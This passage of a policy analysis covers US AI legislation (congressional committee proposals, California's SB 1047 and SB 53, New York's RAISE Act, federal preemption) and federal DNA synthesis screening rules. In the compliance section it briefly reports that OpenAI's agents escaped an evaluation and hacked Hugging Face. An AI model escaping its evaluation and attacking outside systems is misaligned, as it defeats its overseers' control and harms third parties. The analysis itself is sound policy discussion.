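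Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus has eight Republicans and 21 Democrats. To override a veto in the House, 258 Democrats would need 32 Republicans to join them, four times the number in the caucus.

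Its members also disagree about what to do. Whitesides rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, but Greg Casar, another founding member, has proposed banning superintelligence. Jay Obernolte, also a member, favours light national rules. Such a broad group will agree more easily on incident reporting than on when the government may stop a model. Still, it includes the lead sponsors of several rival House bills, who could now merge them.

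Groups like this can also disappear. A bipartisan House task force on AI, led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, published a long report in December 2024. It favoured moving incrementally and leaving each sector to its existing regulators, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). The task force expired with that Congress, and the next month the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for its renewal in *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025).

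### A special committee on AI

Several senators want a more powerful body. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wants a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy. In November, Senator Hickenlooper's office published a similar suggestion for a committee to complement the existing ones. The Senate can create a select committee by itself, as it did in 1998 for the year 2000 computer problem.

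Select committees can usually investigate but can't send bills to the floor. Since 2023, the House has had a Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which focuses on competition with the party. It can hold hearings such as *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), but its members have to take their bills to other committees. Its two leaders still introduced the House version of the BIOSECURE Act.

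On 6 December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a joint congressional committee on AI, modelled on the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she also called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models and on new data centres. Slotkin (2026) wants the committee to have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". Committees can't pass laws, so she presumably means the power to write bills and send them to both chambers. Van Hollen has also called for a joint committee, as has the Center for American Progress, a think tank, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026).

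| Proposal | Who must agree | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| House caucus | Only those who join | Arrange briefings, endorse bills | No power to compel anyone |
| Expert commission | Usually both chambers and the president | Draft detailed proposals | Takes time, and Congress can ignore it |
| Senate select committee | The Senate | Investigate, probably with subpoenas | Probably couldn't send bills to the floor |
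| Joint committee like that of 1946 | Both chambers | Investigate and send bills to both floors | Existing committees would lose power |

The last and perhaps most serious weakness is that the committee would be hard to create. Van Hollen says that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, which is a good reason to have one committee for it but also means that every chair has some authority to lose. Senators can filibuster a resolution creating the committee, so it would normally need 60 votes. Its supporters also lost the chance to have an ally as majority leader when Schumer beat Van Hollen for the post on 1 December (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Schumer has been planning his AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs.

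### The model of 1946

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could belong to the same party. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send the same bill to the House and the Senate, while other joint committees could only study a subject. When the two chambers passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise. A campaign that persuaded the committee therefore cleared several legislative obstacles at once. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, also needed the committee to authorise its new plants, and from 1963 its whole budget.

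The committee's control of information was just as important. The law required the agency to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about secrets that other legislators couldn't see, which meant that few of those legislators could argue with the committee.

Critics came to think the committee was too keen on nuclear power to police it. Several of its leading members represented states with large nuclear laboratories or plants, and it repeatedly pressed the agency to build reactors faster. In 1957 an official study estimated that the worst reactor accident, though very unlikely, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. That year the committee's Price-Anderson Act capped the compensation for any accident at $560 million, or 8% of that damage. Supporters could reply that no private company would have built a reactor without the cap, and that victims were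 guaranteed money they might never have won in court. The committee also held public hearings in 1957 on radioactive fallout, whose danger the agency was playing down. But by the 1970s many legislators no longer trusted one small group to both promote and oversee an industry. Congress split the agency's two roles in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977.

An AI committee could repeat this history faster. Leading the Future had $34 million in hand in late October, or about $1.9 million for each member of an 18-person committee, and Anthropic's allies have money too. In a post that Newsweek quoted, Representative Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, said he doubts Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it". Term limits for members, public hearings and a staff of independent experts would reduce the danger, and so would leaving the promotion of AI to other committees.

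The new committee would also know less than the 1946 committee it is modeled on. The government owned the reactors and bomb factories then, so an agency could tell the committee everything. Today's AI models are built by private companies. Congress could set up the new committee without Trump, but requiring companies to keep it informed would take a law, which he could veto. Without that law, the committee would depend on subpoenas, and it would have to know what to ask for in each one.

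### The British comparison

British MPs can get answers more easily. Ministers sit in Parliament, and its rules and customs oblige them to reply to written questions, though their answers can be evasive. A select committee scrutinises each department, and since 2010 the whole Commons has elected most committee chairs by secret ballot, which makes it harder for party leaders to install a loyalist. The government is expected to respond to each committee report within two months.

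Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London tracked what happened to the recommendations of seven committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40% of them and carried out a similar share, though it was less receptive to proposals for major change. These figures are more trustworthy than most American ones because the count was independent, but they can't show how many of the changes ministers would have made anyway.

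Backbenchers can also secure debates, like the two in the Lords that followed ControlAI's campaign. A debate puts a minister's position on record, but the government can ignore even a motion that passes. Committees can't easily make foreign companies testify. In 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before a committee to answer questions about disinformation.

British committees also lack the American joint committee's power to send its own bills to a vote. In August 2023 the Commons science and technology committee urged the government to include an AI bill in its programme for the coming year, but the government left it out.

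## How state laws put pressure on national governments

Campaigners who can't get a bill through Congress can try a state legislature. They would have far fewer people to persuade in California, whose legislature has 120 members compared with 535 voting members in Congress. State bills can also move fast. On 9 July 2025, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was turning a narrower bill, SB 53, into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The governor signed it 82 days later. Constituents' messages probably also have more influence in the states, since both experiments that found large effects took place in state legislatures.

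A state law can affect people outside the state because an AI developer may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere to avoid maintaining separate models for, say, California and Colorado. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) compares this to the European Union's privacy law, which many global companies chose to apply worldwide.

If the states' rules differ, companies also have a reason to ask Congress for a single national law. By Dunne's count, state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They introduced even more in 2026, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). But a weak national law that cancelled all the state laws would suit these companies at least as well as a strict one.

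Car pollution rules are the best-known precedent. California set the first American limits on exhaust pollution, starting with 1966 models. Other states began to consider their own, and carmakers came to prefer one federal standard to many state ones. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting limits for new cars but let California apply for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been free to copy California's limits but not to write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of limits. In 2009 President Obama announced national limits on cars' greenhouse gas emissions that closely followed California's, and carmakers agreed to drop their lawsuits against the state. The arrangement still depends on the federal government, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling several of California's waivers, including the one for phasing out new petrol cars.

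### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, was much stricter than the law California has now. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

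The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 employees of AI companies. Anthropic won some amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle risks to national security. Critics feared that developers would stop publishing models openly if they could be held liable for how other people used them. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against the bill, which *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual.

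Both chambers passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), other critics had similarly argued that a fixed threshold could cover routine development and miss dangerous models that were cheap to train.

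That criticism is fair, but it can't fully explain the veto. The law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does even less about small, dangerous models. The two bills differ more in how much they demanded of the companies.

### What legislators gave up to get a law

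After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose them so that others can check them. Wiener based the expanded SB 53 on the report, which made the bill awkward for Newsom to reject.

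California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

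Amendments weakened the bill somewhat before it passed. Wiener added mandatory outside audits in July 2025, but the final text in September omitted them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. Late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protection now mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage severe risks, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on weaker general laws.

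New York's RAISE Act went through the same process. Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from the AI industry, sponsored it in the state assembly, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December, and the amendments brought the act close to SB 53.

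| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE, earlier versions | RAISE, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown capability | Required | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Required | Optional, as in SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing very risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Mainly risk staff | Yes | None |
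| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the model's training computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

Legislators dropped every provision that would have kept a dangerous model off the market. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while the ones that became law mostly require what leading companies were already doing. It suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states' bills quickly moved towards a moderate version once one large state had settled on it. But SB 53 was also the first of these bills to list loss of control over an AI system among the risks developers must address, an improvement on its predecessor that the final RAISE Act and the Illinois law also adopted.

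SB 1047 was vetoed and never took effect, whereas two other large states adopted versions of the compromise bill, SB 53, within ten months. Illinois then brought back compulsory audits in July 2026, which no other American jurisdiction required, according to Dunne. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, IAPP reports. A modest first law therefore didn't stop legislators from passing stronger ones. But SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026, two or three years before those deadlines, and that is a long delay given how fast AI is developing.

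### Compliance so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and proved weak in its first major test that July. OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, but the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, Pho reported. Under SB 53, developers generally have to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to report a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The hack might have met that standard, though OpenAI could have disputed it.

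The best evidence on compliance comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traces how commitments changed across the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Zhu checked whether developers' own accounts of their revisions disclosed each material change. In the eight revisions with a written account but no full mark-up, 64% of the changes were not clearly identified. The figure was 30% on a more lenient test, which required the account to name only the general type of commitment that changed.

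Developers also tended to loosen their existing commitments. Of the 306 commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share to 48%. The accounts of these changes did not identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement said that DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability levels.

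SB 53 didn't visibly improve how clearly developers identified changes to their frameworks. They failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu suggests this is because the law requires developers to explain why they changed a framework but not to list what they changed. He relied heavily on language models to classify the changes, and no one else classified them independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

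A framework is difficult to enforce if the developer can quietly rewrite it. SB 53 allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that nobody yet knows what legally counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is also at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, though fines for several violations could add up.

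California's SB 53 has at least produced documents. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework that closely follows the law's wording and lists changes between versions. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list against them. Incident reports are even harder to examine because California exempts them from its public records law, though the state will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

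In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. This approach makes sense when officials know little about a technology. But it only works if the law collects information on the most informative incidents, and in its first year SB 53 missed one of the most important.

### The fight over preemption

The ten-year ban on state AI laws reached the Senate in 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz reworked it so that states that regulated AI would lose some federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors, children's safety groups, and musicians who wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version,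 then changed her mind and proposed removing the ban.

The opposition was less united than the 99 to 1 vote on 1 July suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. Much of the coalition also cared more about children, artists and states' rights than about catastrophic risk. A narrower ban that spared the laws these members wanted could split them from AI safety campaigners, and later proposals have tried this.

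In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, but an executive order is not an act of Congress, so the administration needs a court to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

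In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement claiming that laws like Colorado's conflict with federal law. Colorado's 2024 act aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it, but in May, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to the public. By late November no court had ruled on the administration's preemption arguments.

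The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to change a law. Dunne credits Trump's order with rolling back or narrowing state laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. That is doubtful for Texas, which passed its narrowed AI law six months before the order. Colorado had also already delayed its act in the summer of 2025, and its governor had doubts about it from the start. The order probably strengthened existing opponents of these laws. It did not stop Illinois or California from passing new ones.

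xAI is challenging a different California disclosure law, which requires developers to describe their training data. xAI argues that the requirement violates its freedom of speech and property rights. A district court refused to suspend the law, and California has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI won on free speech, developers could try a similar argument against SB 53.

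Meanwhile, proposals in Congress have become kinder to the states.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What the federal government would require |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing in return |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at model development, for three years | Action on catastrophic risks, and disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Transparency and independent assessment |
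| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws that protect people less than the federal one | Stricter rules, including power to pause a model |

A safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But CSIS found that the draft's frontier AI provisions had the same basic parts as the state laws, which is good evidence that they were modeled on those laws. State laws are less likely to explain why the proposals later became stricter, because the summer's AI incidents and the November elections happened in between.

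### One national rule or many

The case for a single national rule starts with cost, because each extra state law means more lawyers and paperwork, sometimes for the same safety test. This argument isn't very strong for frontier AI alone. If 20 states each passed a law that cost a developer $1 million a year, the total would be at most 4% of revenue for any developer above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the largest. The argument is stronger against the hundreds of other state AI bills, many of which cover small firms that use AI but don't develop it.

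Consistency matters even to a company that can afford the paperwork. A company could have to report the same incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, to different offices and under different definitions. The three frontier laws avoid much of this inconsistency because lawmakers coordinated them. California's emergency office can also accept compliance with an equal or stricter federal rule instead of its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

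A more principled objection is that Californians end up making rules for the whole country. People in Ohio use the same models but can't vote in California, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court has still allowed state laws with large effects elsewhere. In 2023 it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. The ruling leaves Congress free to override such laws, so the objection is a better reason for Congress to act than for a court to strike down SB 53.

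Supporters of preemption also argue that state rules slow American developers down and help China. Laws that mostly require companies to publish what they already do seem unlikely to have that effect. Even the free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment. The argument would be much stronger against a state law that limited how fast developers could improve their models.

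Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to pass a frontier AI law and hasn't. If it had barred state laws in 2025, the country would now have no binding frontier safety rules. States can also try different rules and correct them sooner. Illinois will test whether compulsory audits work, and other states can learn from the result. This is why the campaign groups asked the Senate for a federal floor in their September letter, which ARI published.

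A federal floor would give companies little of what they want, since every stricter state law would still apply. Industry support for a national law depends partly on ending the patchwork of state laws, so campaigners who insist on a floor may lose votes they need in the Senate. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A state could demand faster incident reports but define incidents more narrowly, and a court might take years to decide whether its law qualifies. A possible compromise is the approach Congress took with car emissions, which combines a federal standard with one stricter state standard that other states may copy.

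### New bills in December 2026

Democrats will control Congress from January, but Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive. In early December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator proposed adding to it with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

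California legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines two and endorses both. He thinks AB 1, which the assembly's speaker co-wrote, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been originally, and he expects something like it to pass. SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, goes much further. It would limit the share of computing power that developers may devote to using AI for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and make developers wait before using a new model for such research. It would also let the government limit how quickly capabilities advance. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

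Mowshowitz writes that he would not have supported a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared the state would implement it badly. He now considers that risk worth taking because AI systems may soon improve themselves. The bill could seriously slow AI progress, as he acknowledges, so companies will probably fight it harder than they fought SB 1047. They might also move research out of California if the limits apply only to work done there. If SB 27 looks likely to pass, developers will have a stronger reason to want a national law that stops states from going further.

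## How voluntary DNA screening became a condition of federal money

A government that can't pass a law can still attach conditions to the money it gives out. On 5 November 2026, the White House told scientists with federal research grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Responsible suppliers had been doing this voluntarily for about twenty years, and government advisers had recommended the funding condition in 2006.

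### What suppliers check

Laboratories order DNA online by sending a supplier a sequence, the string of chemical letters that makes up the molecule. The supplier builds the DNA and ships it. Drug companies and universities use synthetic DNA for vaccines and basic research, but somebody could also use it to make a pathogen. Synthesis screening is an attempt to stop such orders before they ship. Software compares each order with genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert examines any close match. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and, for a worrying order, checks whether they have a legitimate use for it. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

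Experts are the expensive part of DNA screening. Suppliers and others told the US health department in 2020 that the experts' work made up a growing share of the cost of DNA as DNA became cheaper, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner, and its customers lose nothing by buying from it because the danger falls on everyone else.

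### The industry writes its own code

In June 2006 a reporter for the British newspaper The Guardian used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA and have it sent to a house in London. Scientists had helped him make the fragment as harmless as possible. The story led to calls for regulation. Suppliers already had reason to worry about a 2004 law that made synthesising smallpox without permission a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. Its wording was so broad that a supplier feared helping to break it by accident. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible rules before anything went wrong.

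In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended mandatory common standards for screening. It also recommended tying federal funding to the use of compliant suppliers, the core of the policy the White House adopted twenty years later. Officials from several agencies considered the matter from 2007 and preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it as the science changed and wouldn't have to build a regulator.

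Competition nearly weakened the industry's screening code. In 2009 a group of German companies was finishing a code under which human experts would review suspicious orders. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a fully automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics pointed out that many companies already screened more thoroughly than that, and by September the two suppliers had withdrawn the proposal. In November they joined three other suppliers in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol did include expert review.

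The government published draft guidance eight days later and the final version in October 2010. It was the first national guidance of its kind in the world, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Epstein and colleagues recount that some in the industry thought it recommended less than they were already doing. By 2015, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute had found that most suppliers complied. But voluntary guidance left room for uneven practice, and *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* attributes inconsistent judgements of risk to gaps in the guidance.

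### From guidance to a funding condition

The Venter Institute researchers had pointed out that federally funded scientists bought a very large share of the DNA sold in the United States, so a condition on their grants would give suppliers a strong incentive to screen. For years nobody acted on this. In January 2018 Canadian scientists published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The White House began reviewing the 2010 guidance that year, but the effort lapsed. The health department reopened the review in August 2020 and finished it in October 2023.

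Some states tried to act before the federal government did. A 2021 bill in Maryland would have made suppliers get a certificate or pay up to $1,000 a day. The state's technology council objected that the issue needed federal regulation, not a patchwork of state laws, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. AI companies now make the same argument. In 2022 California passed a narrower law, a small-scale version of the later federal funding condition. It required one of the state's public university systems to adopt guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards, and asked the other to do the same.

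Artificial intelligence finally moved the federal government. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI treated biology as one of the places where AI could do the most harm, and it told agencies to make screening a condition of research grants. The White House published the details in 2024 as the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.)

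The condition influenced suppliers even before it took effect. In its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, the supplier Molecular Assemblies noted that recipients of federal money had to buy from compliant companies, and declared itself one. The framework's main weakness was that suppliers vouched for themselves in this way. The agencies that were supposed to develop tests of their screening had not produced any by the time Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

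*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. It explains the increase with Kingdon's theory of policy windows. Covid-19 and AI had made the problem vivid, the industry's protocols offered a workable solution, and the politics were favourable because suppliers supported a mandate and intelligence agencies were reporting other countries' biological weapons programmes. The count is a better measure of attention than of results, since it includes two letters and five entries for bills that had not become law. But the explanation is convincing. The pressure came from scientists, a newspaper, security officials and the regulated companies, and voters had almost no visible part in it.

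### The framework falls and a replacement arrives

The framework's conditions were due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later Trump signed executive order 14292, which withdrew them but told officials to write a version with stronger enforcement by August 2025 and, by November, a strategy for research that receives no federal money. Officials missed both deadlines. For well over a year, the health department's preparedness office said on its page about the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* only that a replacement was coming. Some researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they no longer knew which guidance applied.

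Supporters adjusted their case to the new president. In July 2025 Scott Weathers of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that later published the coalition letter to Senate leaders, sent the White House *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*. It praised the order as "America First" and presented screening as a way to protect the country's lead in biotechnology. That month the administration's AI Action Plan also backed screening, which the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* cites as evidence of support on the right. Worry about China also helped. A House committee raised concerns with the FBI about the supplier GenScript's ties to China, according to the Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). The Trump administration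 could therefore keep, on national security grounds, a policy that began under Biden as a safeguard against AI.

On 3 June 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the campaign by signing an open letter that asked Congress for mandatory screening. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter, which had 69 signatories according to the emerging biotechnology commission, NSCEB (2026). The letter, which GEN reprinted as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), argues that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. It acknowledges that the evidence about present threats is "genuinely mixed", but argues that screening is worth having whatever one thinks of AI. It also asks suppliers to keep records of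 orders so that investigators could trace a threat that got through.

The AI executives gave up little by signing, because DNA suppliers would do the screening. The rule would also place a safeguard outside the executives' own products. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of their attitude to regulation than signatures on a letter about their own models would be. That doesn't make it a bad rule, and biologists had wanted it long before.

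The White House issued its policy five months after the letter. The letter was probably not the main cause, since it was addressed to Congress and the executive order had required a new policy since May 2025. The letter also called for a law covering every DNA order, and the White House policy does not go that far.

### How the November policy works

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6, governs buyers directly and suppliers indirectly. The clearest account is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The policy has five main parts:

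- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST also keeps the list of dangerous sequences and tests suppliers by playing the part of a bad customer.
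- New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.
- Screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. Suppliers also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
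- A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

The threat to the whole university may matter most, because it leads universities to do much of the enforcement. A scientist in a hurry might risk an order from a cheap supplier, but the university could lose far more than the scientist saves, so it has a strong reason to block the purchase. The policy also makes compliance relevant to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

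The policy phases in over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

A funding condition changes a supplier's behaviour when the share of sales it governs is larger than the share of profit that compliance costs. Suppose a supplier makes $10 profit on each order and screening would cost it $3, or 30% of that profit. If it screens all of its 100 orders, it makes $700. If it screens none, it loses the customers who must use a certified supplier. When those customers place 40 of the orders, it makes $600 on the other 60, so it does better to screen. When they place only 20, it makes $800 on the other 80, so it does better not to screen.

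Federal grants probably meet that threshold for suppliers to universities. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the government funds about 75% of American life sciences research. But drug companies also buy a lot of DNA, so federal money could pay for well under 75% of orders.

### Buyers without federal money

A company or individual who takes no federal money can still buy from an uncertified supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts research without federal money at about 25% of the work on human pathogens in the United States. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to. In the example above, a supplier with 40 federally funded orders would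 earn the most, $880, by screening only those orders.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress are meant to close the gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), in January 2026. It would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or the machines to make it to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and those that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. The bill would also set up a system for comparing suspicious orders across suppliers without exposing customers' secrets.

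House members introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August, and leaders sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. The bill's official purpose is to secure DNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce", so it may reach further than S. 3741, which applies only to sales to people in the United States. NTI sees strengths in each bill and wants Congress to merge them into one that covers American suppliers' sales to both domestic and foreign customers and keeps the Senate bill's one-year deadline for rules.

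Neither bill had visibly advanced beyond committee by the autumn, but a milder one, H.R. 3029, had. It would support voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The Congressional Record shows that the House took it up under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and it reached the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50.

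| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 | H.R. 3029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers it covers | Those selling to federally funded researchers | All those selling to US customers | None are obliged to screen |
| Who sets the details | NIST | Commerce Department, with NIST's help | NIST develops voluntary standards |
| Main penalty | Buyers lose federal funding | Up to $500,000 for a person, $750,000 for a company | None |
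| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years | No binding rule to review |
| How it stands | In force in stages until October 2027 | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee | Passed the House |

Any of the three bills that has not passed by the end of this Congress will lapse, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress. A law would last longer than NSTM-6, which a future president can revise as easily as Trump withdrew the framework before it.

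### Objections

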